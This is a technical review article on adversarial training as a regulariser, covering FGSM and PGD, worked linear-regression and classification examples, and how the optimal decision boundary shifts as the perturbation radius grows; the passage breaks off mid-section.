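# Adversarial training as a regulariser on small and medium datasets: when worst-case perturbations improve clean accuracy and when they damage the decision boundary

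## How training on worst-case perturbations works

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to altered versions of its training data. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training example that would most increase the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed example with its original label. Researchers developed the method as a defence. An image classifier that names an object correctly can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier trained on such changes resists them better. The method also limits how closely a model can fit its training examples, which raises accuracy on ordinary data for some datasets and lowers it, sometimes badly, for others.

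### Overfitting and the size of a dataset

A classifier computes its answer from an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are on labelled examples. A flexible enough model can fit every training example exactly (statisticians call this interpolation) and still do poorly on new ones. A model overfits when it fits accidents of the sample in a way that raises error on new data. For example, if nearly all the herons in a few hundred bird photographs stand in reeds, the model may learn to recognise reeds. Deep networks are prone to overfitting because they have so many weights, as the tutorial *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting* (2019) explains, and they need plentiful training data to avoid it.

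A regulariser is anything in training that restrains the fit in order to improve results on new data. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and data augmentation adds shifted, flipped or noisy copies of the training examples. Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test examples that the model gets right, measures how well adversarial training works as a regulariser. The method was originally meant to improve robust accuracy, the share that the model still gets right after the worst allowed perturbation.

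A medium-sized dataset has between a few hundred and about a hundred thousand labelled examples. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) puts many academic benchmarks for tabular data at 1,000 to 100,000 rows, and warns that with little data the random seed can dominate a comparison between methods. The number of examples also has to be judged against the size of the model, since a thousand examples are plenty for a straight line with two parameters but very few for a network with ten million. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) account for this in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, which analyses linear classifiers with one weight per input dimension. They let the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow without limit while holding the ratio between them fixed.

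### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses nearby:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its label and L for the loss. S(x) is the set of changed versions of x that the inner maximisation may choose from. It usually holds every input within a radius ε of x, so its contents depend on how distance is measured. Under the maximum norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel of an image move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels at the same time. Under the Euclidean norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others.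 *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formula the standard statement of the method, and *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) still starts from it.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The procedure that computes how the loss responds to each weight can also compute how it responds to each input coordinate. That second set of numbers is the input gradient. Under the maximum norm every coordinate has its own allowance, so the best move on a straight-line estimate is to use all of it everywhere, in whichever direction raises the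 loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(input gradient)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the point outside the perturbation set, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. For MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels within a radius of 8, starting from a random point in the perturbation set.

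The loss surface of a network has many peaks, and PGD could stop on a low one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks PGD reached were far apart but had nearly the same height. The paper acknowledges that an isolated higher peak could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it.

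Once x′ is found, the outer minimisation takes an ordinary training step. It holds x′ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. The worst x′ may change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the worst point is unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss still equals the gradient of the plain loss at that point. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem motivates the procedure without proving that it works. In the experiments, the loss on perturbed examples did fall steadily. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient calculations to every weight update.

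Using one-step FGSM instead of PGD reduces the computation, but the training can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8, it reached 95.1% accuracy on FGSM-perturbed test images and 0.0% on PGD-perturbed ones. Its clean accuracy was 90.3%, against 95.2% for ordinary training. The network did better on FGSM-perturbed images than on clean ones because it had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. The problem is less severe at small radii, where the loss is nearly linear and FGSM lands near the point that PGD would find.

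### A penalty on sensitivity

That straight-line estimate also shows why worst-case training regularises at all. Write x′ = x + v, where v is the perturbation, and let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. For small v,

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + g · v

The first term does not depend on v, so the inner maximisation only has to make g · v as large as the radius allows. The largest value of g · v over all v of size at most 1 is the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖∗. With a budget of ε the maximum is ε times as large, and so

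worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖∗

If the maximum norm limits the perturbation, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g, because the worst-case perturbation changes every coordinate by the full amount allowed. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. Adversarial training at a small radius therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on sensitivity to the inputs, with ε setting the penalty's strength. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result for general norms and note that the Euclidean case reproduces double backpropagation, a 1991 regulariser designed to improve accuracy on new data rather than to resist attacks. For linear regression, the link to penalties on the weights can be exact.

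The approximation captures much of the effect of adversarial training, even at radii meant for defence. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang, 2024) penalised the input gradient directly, using only unperturbed images, and reached 52% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 56% for the best PGD training. The result depended on networks built from smooth functions. In networks made of straight pieces with sharp corners, the gradient at a point is a less reliable guide to what happens a short distance away.

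A two-input logistic classifier with weights w = (2, −1) gives the input x = (1, 1) a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. If the label is y = +1, the margin, which is the label times the score, is also 1. A positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.313. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the worst point is (0.9, 1.1), because lowering the first input and raising the second both reduce the score. The margin there is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, and the loss is 0.403. The gradient approximation gives 0.394, which is slightly too low because the loss curves upward.

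Random noise of the same size could land on any of four corners:

| Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 1.3 | 0.241 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| (0.9, 1.1), worst case | 0.7 | 0.403 |

If the four corners are equally likely, the average margin is still 1 and the average loss is 0.318. Random noise therefore raises the loss by 0.005, compared with 0.090 for the worst case. The first-order effect of noise is zero because positive and negative values of g · v cancel, so the increase comes from the curvature of the loss. Training with worst-case noise adds a penalty on first derivatives of the loss, whereas training with random input noise approximately adds one on second derivatives. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) restates the general result for random noise, which goes back to Christopher Bishop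 in 1995.

The gap between the effects of worst-case perturbations and random noise widens with the number of inputs. If all d weights of a linear model have similar size, a worst-case perturbation shifts the score in proportion to d, because every small change pushes it in the same direction. Random noise mostly cancels and typically shifts the score in proportion to √d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the difference is a factor of 28. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM-perturbed digits, about as many as a network trained without noise, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

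In the logistic case, the worst perturbation under the maximum norm lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the example. Because this reduction happens inside the loss function, its effect almost disappears once the model classifies an example with a large margin, where the loss is nearly flat. Weight decay on the absolute weights does not fade in this way, and the difference matters a great deal for small datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues found that on MNIST even a decay coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% training error, whereas adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 gave good results. But if a model is too weak to fit its data, the margins stay small, the penalty persists, and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

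### Inputs, embeddings and weights

Perturbing the input directly makes sense when it consists of continuous numbers. Adding 0.01 to a word means nothing, so for text, researchers instead perturb the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model first converts pieces of text into. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) applies the FGSM formula at this layer with a radius of 0.0001. The resulting point usually corresponds to no actual sentence, so whether the label still holds depends on distances in embedding space.

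Adversarial training can also perturb the activations of a network's hidden layers, with mixed results. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gained accuracy only when they perturbed the outputs of every layer, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input worked better for networks whose activations have no upper limit. Such a network can make its activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters by comparison.

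Training can also perturb the weights instead of the inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the best-known method of this kind, looks for the small joint change to the weights that most raises the loss on a batch of examples. The problem is still min-max, but it penalises sensitivity to changes in the weights. Because the examples stay the same, the perturbation cannot make their labels wrong.

### Two opposed expectations

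Researchers have hoped to improve clean accuracy with adversarial training since they first tried it. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes invisible to the eye could make an image network classify almost any image as an ostrich, and then added such images to the training data. This reduced a small MNIST network's error on clean test digits from 1.6% with weight decay alone to below 1.2%. Generating each example required a slow optimisation, which FGSM replaced with a single gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed digits and cut the error of a network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits. A larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, and averaged 0.78% with it. Goodfellow and colleagues had also changed the rule for when to stop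 training, so the perturbations may not explain the whole difference.

Results like these encouraged the view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, which *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes as popular. If a good classifier should ignore small perturbations, the most confusing perturbed copy of an example is also the most instructive one to add. On this view, adversarial training supplies missing data, so it should help most where data is scarcest. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking a human expert to label new points, with the expert replaced by a rule that copies the label of the nearest known example. This rule works only when the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

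It is equally natural to expect adversarial training to reduce clean accuracy, because the model has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each point correctly, and a boundary that separates neighbourhoods can be much more complicated than one that separates points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned well from clean images predicted the same class for every input after PGD training. Their wide CIFAR-10 network still learned the task, but its clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even in a simple model of the data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm.

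More recent theory weakens the point about complexity but further supports the one about data. Morris and colleagues show that with sufficiently flexible classifiers, the robust boundary stays close to that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. When the Bayes boundary is smooth, the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε. With a finite sample, however, their guarantee may require as many as ε^(−3d) examples in d dimensions, which is 10^30 for a radius of 0.1 and ten inputs. No medium-sized dataset is close to that size, although far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

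Published defences also tend to reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the radius, and only two models beat their counterparts, by 0.4 points each. However, their designers had chosen radii for defence and trained on the full datasets. The results may not carry over to a much smaller radius on a few hundred examples, where the two arguments lead to opposite predictions. If worst-case training supplies missing data, its advantage in clean accuracy should grow as the dataset shrinks, but if it requires more than the data can support, the damage should grow instead.

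## Linear regression on 442 diabetes patients

In linear regression, the penalty that adversarial training adds has an exact formula at every perturbation radius. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) analysed this penalty and compared it with older regularisers on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Each patient has ten features: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to predict how far the disease has progressed.

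### The worst-case squared error

Write β for the list of coefficients and r = y − x · β for a patient's residual, the gap between the outcome and the prediction. Perturbing the features by v changes the prediction by v · β. If v has size at most ε, this change can take any value from −ε‖β‖∗ to +ε‖β‖∗, where ‖β‖∗ is the dual norm of the coefficients. The worst perturbation pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the absolute residual grows from |r| to |r| + ε‖β‖∗. Squaring this and averaging over the patients gives

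worst-case error = average of (|r| + ε‖β‖∗)²

The inner maximisation has gone, and what remains is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Multiplying out the square shows the penalty:

worst-case error = average of r² + 2ε‖β‖∗ × (average of |r|) + ε²‖β‖∗²

The first term is the mean squared error, and the other two penalise large coefficients. Under the maximum norm, ‖β‖∗ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Lasso, a standard regression method, adds λ times the same sum to the squared error, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The Euclidean version is closest to ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients and shrinks them without setting any to zero. Neither method has a term like the middle one, whose strength depends on how badly the model fits.

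### Two points and one coefficient

Suppose there is a single feature and two training points, (1, 1.5) and (−1, −0.5). The model predicts b times the feature. For b between 0.5 and 1.5, the absolute residuals are 1.5 − b and b − 0.5, so adversarial training minimises

(1.5 − b + εb)² + (b − 0.5 + εb)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives b = (2 − ε)/(2 + 2ε²). The coefficient is 1 at radius 0, about 0.865 at 0.2 and 0.6 at 0.5. At a radius of about 0.618 it reaches 0.5, where the line passes exactly through the second point. Lowering b any further would reopen that point's residual and widen the other one. As long as ε is below 1, this costs more than the smaller coefficient saves, so b stays at 0.5. Beyond 1 the saving is larger, and b drops straight to zero. (At exactly 1, every value from 0 to 0.5 does equally well.)

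The training error rises as soon as the coefficient starts to shrink. Whether the test error falls depends on the true slope, which the model does not know. If the true slope is 0.8, the sample has exaggerated it, and some shrinkage helps. For test inputs of 1 and −1, the squared error in excess of the unavoidable noise is (b − 0.8)²:

| Radius | Coefficient | Mean squared training error | Excess test error |
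|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.268 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.410 | 0.040 |
| 0.618 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.090 |
| above 1 | 0 | 1.250 | 0.640 |

The best radius is about 0.28, where the coefficient is almost exactly 0.8. The benefit is gone at 0.5, and beyond that the model underfits and does worse than it would with no regularisation. If the true slope were 1 or more, every radius that shrank the coefficient would make the model worse. Because the true slope is unknown, statisticians usually choose the penalty by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the training data, measure the error on the rest, and pick the penalty that gives the lowest error.

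### Coefficient paths

For the diabetes data, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted how the ten coefficients change with the radius, and drew the same plots for Lasso and ridge regression as λ changes. Training under the maximum norm gives paths that are almost indistinguishable from Lasso's, including coefficients at exactly zero. Under the Euclidean norm the paths resemble those of ridge regression, with one difference. Ridge coefficients only approach zero as λ grows, whereas adversarial training sets all of them to zero once

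ε ≥ ‖sum of x × y‖ / (sum of |y|)

The numerator uses the same norm that limits the perturbation. In the two-point example, the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, the radius at which the coefficient became zero.

The middle term of the formula explains why the paths agree so well. Suppose every feature averages zero across the patients, all outcomes are positive, and the coefficients are small enough that every prediction stays below the patient's outcome. All the residuals are then positive, and their average equals the average outcome for any such coefficients. The middle term becomes a fixed number times ‖β‖∗, so the whole penalty depends on the coefficients only through their norm, as Lasso's does. Each radius then corresponds to some value of λ, although no simple formula converts one into the other.

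The diabetes data satisfy the last of these conditions on only part of the path. The appendix to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* marks that part. The curves remain very similar outside it. If the features are spread symmetrically around zero, the contributions of positive and negative residuals nearly cancel in a large sample, so the match holds approximately.

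In the two-point example, the average absolute residual is 0.5 for every b between 0.5 and 1.5, so the coefficient shrinks smoothly in that range, as it would under an ordinary penalty. It then stays flat at 0.5 before dropping suddenly. This does not happen with lasso, which gives b = 1 − λ/2 until b reaches zero, or with ridge regression, which gives b = 1/(1 + λ).

### More coefficients than examples

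A linear model with ten coefficients cannot fit the outcomes of all 442 patients exactly. A model with more coefficients than examples usually can, in infinitely many ways. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training below a certain radius yields the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, a 2022 preprint, had already reported the same result.

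At a very small radius, the model therefore still fits the noise exactly, and the radius only affects which of the exact fits it ends up with. When all residuals are zero, the worst-case error reduces to ε²‖β‖∗², so training selects the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Shrinking them further would make some residuals nonzero, and the middle term grows in direct proportion to the size of those residuals. The reduction from smaller coefficients carries an extra factor of ε, so at small radii it cannot offset this increase. In lasso and ridge regression, residuals enter the objective only as squares, which are negligible when the residuals are tiny. Both methods therefore give up exact interpolation at any positive λ and approach it only as λ goes to zero.

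The threshold radius is 1/(n × the largest |α|), where n is the number of examples. Each example has its own α, which measures how fast the smallest possible norm grows when that example's outcome changes. Computing the α values takes one further optimisation. In synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error jumped from zero at the predicted radius. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same jump in an enlarged version of the diabetes data, where the inputs were random cosine functions of the ten original features.

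They also tested real data with far more features than examples, using genetic markers to predict a trait of wheat lines. With 1,000 markers, adversarial training under the maximum norm at its best radius and a well-tuned Lasso both had clearly lower test error than the corresponding minimum-norm interpolator. The three methods' errors became much more similar as the number of markers rose to 16,000. So worst-case training can reduce overfitting in a linear model, but only once the radius is large enough that the model no longer fits the training data exactly.

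### Why the radius can ignore the noise level

Lasso's standard guarantee on prediction error requires a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, σ, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the middle term adjusts for the noise automatically, because noisier outcomes leave larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty.

The two-point example shows this if both outcomes are lowered by 0.5, so that the points become (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and lie exactly on a line of slope 1. Lasso and ridge regression give the same coefficients as before, because for fixed features their coefficients depend only on the sum of x × y, which is still 2. Adversarial training, however, now keeps b at 1 for every radius below 1, whereas with the original, noisier points it started to shrink b as soon as the radius rose above 0.

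Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for adversarial training under the maximum norm. They assume bounded features and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With n samples and p features, Lasso needs a penalty λ proportional to σ√(log p / n), while adversarial training needs a radius proportional to √(log p / n). Both then have a prediction error of order σ√(log p / n), measured at the training inputs. The radius doesn't depend on σ because it is set by the ratio ‖sum of x × noise‖ / (sum of |noise|), and doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The square-root Lasso, an earlier method, can also be tuned without knowing σ.

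The guarantee describes how an upper bound on the error scales, so it does not imply that one radius is best for every dataset. In the two-point example, the best radius depended on the true slope. For large samples, the guarantee also requires a radius above the interpolation threshold, consistent with the earlier point that smaller radii leave the noise in the fit.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) derived a practical rule from this in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They repeatedly replace the outcomes with random Gaussian numbers, compute the smallest radius that sets all coefficients to zero each time, and take the 95th percentile of these radii. A model trained at this radius on pure noise will have all its coefficients at zero 95% of the time. The rule uses only the features and needs no cross-validation.

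### Test error with the default radius

The 2024 paper compares this default radius with cross-validated Lasso and ridge regression on seven datasets. The scores are R², the share of the variation in unperturbed test outcomes that a model explains:

| Dataset | Examples | Adversarial, maximum norm | Lasso, cross-validated | Adversarial, Euclidean | Ridge, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
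| Air pollution and mortality | 60 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| House sales | 21,613 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Diamond prices | about 54,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Adversarial training never beats its cross-validated counterpart, and the larger gaps are mostly on the smaller datasets. But it gives a reasonable setting without tuning. By contrast, ridge regression at its software default scored only 0.61 on the 60 pollution records, and on all seven datasets Lasso at its default did no better than predicting the average.

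There was also little overfitting to reduce in the diabetes data. Estimating p coefficients by ordinary least squares adds an error of roughly p/n times the noise variance, or 2.3% for 10 coefficients and 442 patients. The best linear models leave about 62% of the variation unexplained, so even perfect regularisation could raise R² by only about 0.014. The default radius under the maximum norm gave an R² 0.04 lower than Lasso, which suggests that it shrank the coefficients too far. More flexible models are more prone to overfitting. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, scored 0.30 on the same patients, and a small neural network scored 0.20.

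At the other extreme, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested 504 wheat lines with 55,067 genetic markers each. Adversarial training with the default radius scored 0.35 and cross-validated Lasso scored 0.38, but resampling the data changed both scores by much more than this difference. Adversarial training had a clear advantage only on perturbed test data. When every feature of the diabetes test set could be perturbed by up to 0.2, the adversarially trained model scored 0.20 and Lasso scored 0.04.

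### Penalties inside and outside the loss

The adversarial penalty is inside the loss, so it grows with the residuals in regression but shrinks as the margins grow in classification. Weight decay is outside the loss, so it does not scale with the residuals or the margins.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, doubted that this fading is much use in practice. They describe a logistic classifier's score as the length of its weight vector times the signed distance of the example from the boundary. Weight decay controls the length, and so how steeply the loss changes with distance. Training on worst-case Euclidean perturbations instead subtracts ε from every distance, as if each example had moved towards the wrong side. The penalty can fade only for examples that are still confidently correct after this move, which requires a small ε. Few examples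 are confidently correct early in training, so the penalty acts at full strength and shrinks the weights, which keeps the margins small and therefore the penalty strong.

Galloway and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Training on FGSM perturbations with a radius of 0.25 raised its error on clean digits from 1.6% to about 4%. Weight decay strong enough to give some robustness also raised the clean error to 4%. At a radius of 0.5 adversarial training failed altogether, an extreme case of a linear classifier losing its signal. They prefer weight decay because it stays stable at any strength. Their experiment supports that preference for large radii, but it used thousands of clean digits with only 784 pixels each, so it provides little evidence about small radii on scarce data.

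### Support vector machines and a shared budget

For one classic method, the penalty outside the loss is itself the result of worst-case training. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), together with a penalty on the size of its weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that

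sum of hinge losses + c‖w‖

equals the worst-case sum of hinge losses when the perturbations of all the training examples together have a total size of at most c, measured in the dual norm. The result requires that no straight boundary classifies every training example correctly.

At least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, and its hinge loss rises linearly as it moves further away. Using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖, and splitting the budget among several examples cannot raise it more.

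Adversarial training usually gives each example its own perturbation budget. If any one example can move by c, all of them can move by c at once, so with 442 examples the total could reach 442c. Xu and colleagues argue that this is far too cautious for ordinary noise, which rarely pushes every example in its most harmful direction. They cite earlier experiments in which a plain regularised classifier often did better than one trained with separate budgets.

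They also used the equivalence to explain why regularisation works on new data. A test example can count as a perturbed copy of a training example if the two have the same label and lie within distance c of each other. As the sample grows, the share of test examples with such a match approaches 100%, and the regularised training loss limits the error on them. This is a precise version of the idea that perturbations stand in for missing data. But the proof divides the input space into small cells and requires the training and test examples to fill them in similar proportions. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is weak for a few hundred examples with many features.

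A shared budget also connects adversarial training to distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. If that distance is the average distance the data have to move, some examples can move far while others don't move. Adversarial training is the special case in which no example may move further than ε.

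In linear regression the two versions are easy to compare. Suppose that the root mean square of the perturbation sizes, rather than each size separately, must not exceed ε. The worst allocation gives more of the budget to patients with larger residuals, and the result is

worst-case error = (root mean square residual + ε‖β‖∗)²

For the maximum norm, minimising this is the same as fitting the square-root Lasso. Expanding it gives the earlier formula, except that the root mean square residual replaces the average absolute residual. With Gaussian residuals, the average absolute residual is about 80% of the root mean square residual, so the two penalties differ little. Separate budgets are therefore much less of a problem here, where the average budget per example is the same, than in the support vector case, where covering one large movement multiplied the total budget.

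### Kernel models and recent theory

A kernel model is a linear model on a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the input, so it can fit curves. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, perturb those features instead of the input. The worst-case error then has the same form as before, with the fitted function's norm in place of ‖β‖∗. This error is also an upper bound on the worst-case error for a corresponding set of input perturbations, so the method protects against those too.

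With a radius proportional to 1/√n, the error bound is of order σR/√n, where R is the size of the true function. Kernel ridge regression achieves this only if its λ is set using the ratio σ/R; otherwise its bound grows to (σ² + R²)/√n. Linear models have a second bound of order σ²p/n, the same rate as ordinary least squares, when the radius is below (σ/R)(p/n). So with few features and many examples, a sufficiently small radius preserves this rate, but the bound does not show any benefit from using a positive radius. Both results cover only errors at the training inputs, and the paper leaves new inputs for later work.

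On several benchmarks, the kernel method matched or beat cross-validated kernel ridge regression on clean data, although it still used cross-validation to choose the kernel width. On the abalone data, both methods had an R² of 0.57 when the kernel method used its default radius. Fixing the radius at 0.01 gave 0.56, but at 0.1 the method underfit and R² fell to 0.38. Under strong perturbations of the input, however, the larger radius gave the best score of all the methods tested.

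Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied how a linear model learns from a stream of new examples under adversarial training. With perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm, the model's error evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that change during training. Both depend on the size of the coefficients relative to the prediction error. If training converges, the final coefficients solve a ridge regression problem. The resemblance to ridge regression therefore applies to the training process as well as the solution, although the theory tracks error under perturbation and does not establish when clean test error falls.

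Perturbing the original inputs of a kernel model is harder, because the worst perturbation no longer has a simple formula. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still describes this as an open problem and offers an approximation for small radii. It also warns that methods based on perturbing the computed features are often too conservative, because no change in the input could produce many of the perturbations they guard against.

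## How the decision boundary moves as the perturbation radius grows

A linear classifier has a straight boundary, so worst-case training can only shift or tilt it. To study boundaries of other shapes, theorists let a two-class classifier divide the input space in any way. They usually also treat the data distribution as known, which removes sampling error. The Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every point, then has the lowest possible clean error. As worst-case training moves the boundary away from the Bayes boundary, clean error can therefore only stay the same or rise.

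### A penalty on boundary length

Robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, has two sources. The classifier gets some examples wrong without any perturbation. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the boundary that a move of at most ε takes them across. Therefore

robust error = clean error + share of examples that are correct but within ε of the boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved that this holds exactly at every radius and for any measure of distance, both for a finite sample and for a whole distribution.

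In two dimensions, the added term at the Bayes boundary is roughly ε times the length of the boundary times the density of the data around it. The points within ε of the boundary form a strip of width 2ε. On each side, only the examples of the class predicted there count towards the term. The two classes are equally dense at the Bayes boundary, so about half the examples in the strip count. Bungert and Stinson (2022) showed in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, for continuous densities, the term divided by ε approaches the length of the boundary as ε goes to zero, with each stretch weighted by the density of the data there.

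Worst-case training therefore favours short boundaries that run through sparse data. If both labels are equally likely throughout a region, every boundary through it has the same clean error, and training with a vanishing radius selects the one with the smallest weighted length. A wiggle that captures a few mislabelled examples adds length and prevents few errors, so a large enough radius removes it. But a sharp corner in the true boundary also adds length. Bungert and colleagues proved that, under the Euclidean norm, there is always an optimal robust classifier without corners, even if the Bayes boundary has them.

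### Density and curvature

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, followed the optimal boundary as the radius grows from zero. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and the classifier assigns class 1 to the left of a point b and class 0 to the right. Moving b slightly to the right protects the class 1 examples at b − ε, because they are now just out of reach of the boundary. It also exposes the class 0 examples at b + ε. At the optimum the two effects cancel:

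density of class 1 at b − ε = density of class 0 at b + ε

If the classes are equally common and follow bell curves of equal width, the midpoint between the two peaks satisfies this equation at every radius. Frank (2024) showed in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the midpoint stays optimal until ε reaches half the distance between the peaks, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy up to that radius. Beyond it, predicting the same class everywhere is optimal.

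Curves of unequal width behave differently. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −1.36 and 1.36 to the narrower class and has an error of 33.9%. At a radius of 0.5, Frank's formula gives boundaries at ±2.35. This moves each boundary outwards by almost twice the radius, towards sparser data, and raises the clean error to 38.9%.

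In more than one dimension, curvature matters too. Write ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the densities of the two classes, ρ for their sum, and κ for the curvature of the boundary, which is 1/r for a circle of radius r. As ε starts to grow from zero, the boundary of the class 1 region retreats inwards at the rate

(slope of ρ + ρκ) / (slope of ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where each slope is taken in the outward direction. A large denominator means that the more likely class changes abruptly at the boundary, which holds it in place. Where the labels stay ambiguous over a wide band, the boundary moves easily. García Trillos and Murray point out that training with an explicit penalty on boundary length, weighted by density, gives the same initial rate.

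One of their examples isolates the effect of curvature. The inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the probability of class 0 equals the distance from the centre, so the Bayes classifier assigns class 1 to everything within 0.5. In d dimensions this inner region starts to shrink at d − 1 times the rate at which ε grows. In two dimensions, solving their equation for the optimal radius of the region gives:

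| ε | Radius of the class 1 region | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 25.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.472 | 25.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.437 | 25.4% |
| 0.075 | 0.389 | 26.0% |
| 0.088 | 0.354 | 26.7% |
| 0.09 | no region left | 33.3% |

The clean error hardly rises at first, because the examples that change sides were almost equally likely to have either label. At a perturbation radius ε of about 0.089, the class 1 region disappears. The region's own radius is still almost four times ε at that point, but predicting class 0 everywhere now gives a lower robust error than keeping the region.

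### When a small region disappears

A simpler example shows when a region survives. The inputs are spread evenly along a line. On an island of width w, the favoured class has density p and the other class has density q, where p > q and p + q = 1. Outside the island, the densities are reversed.

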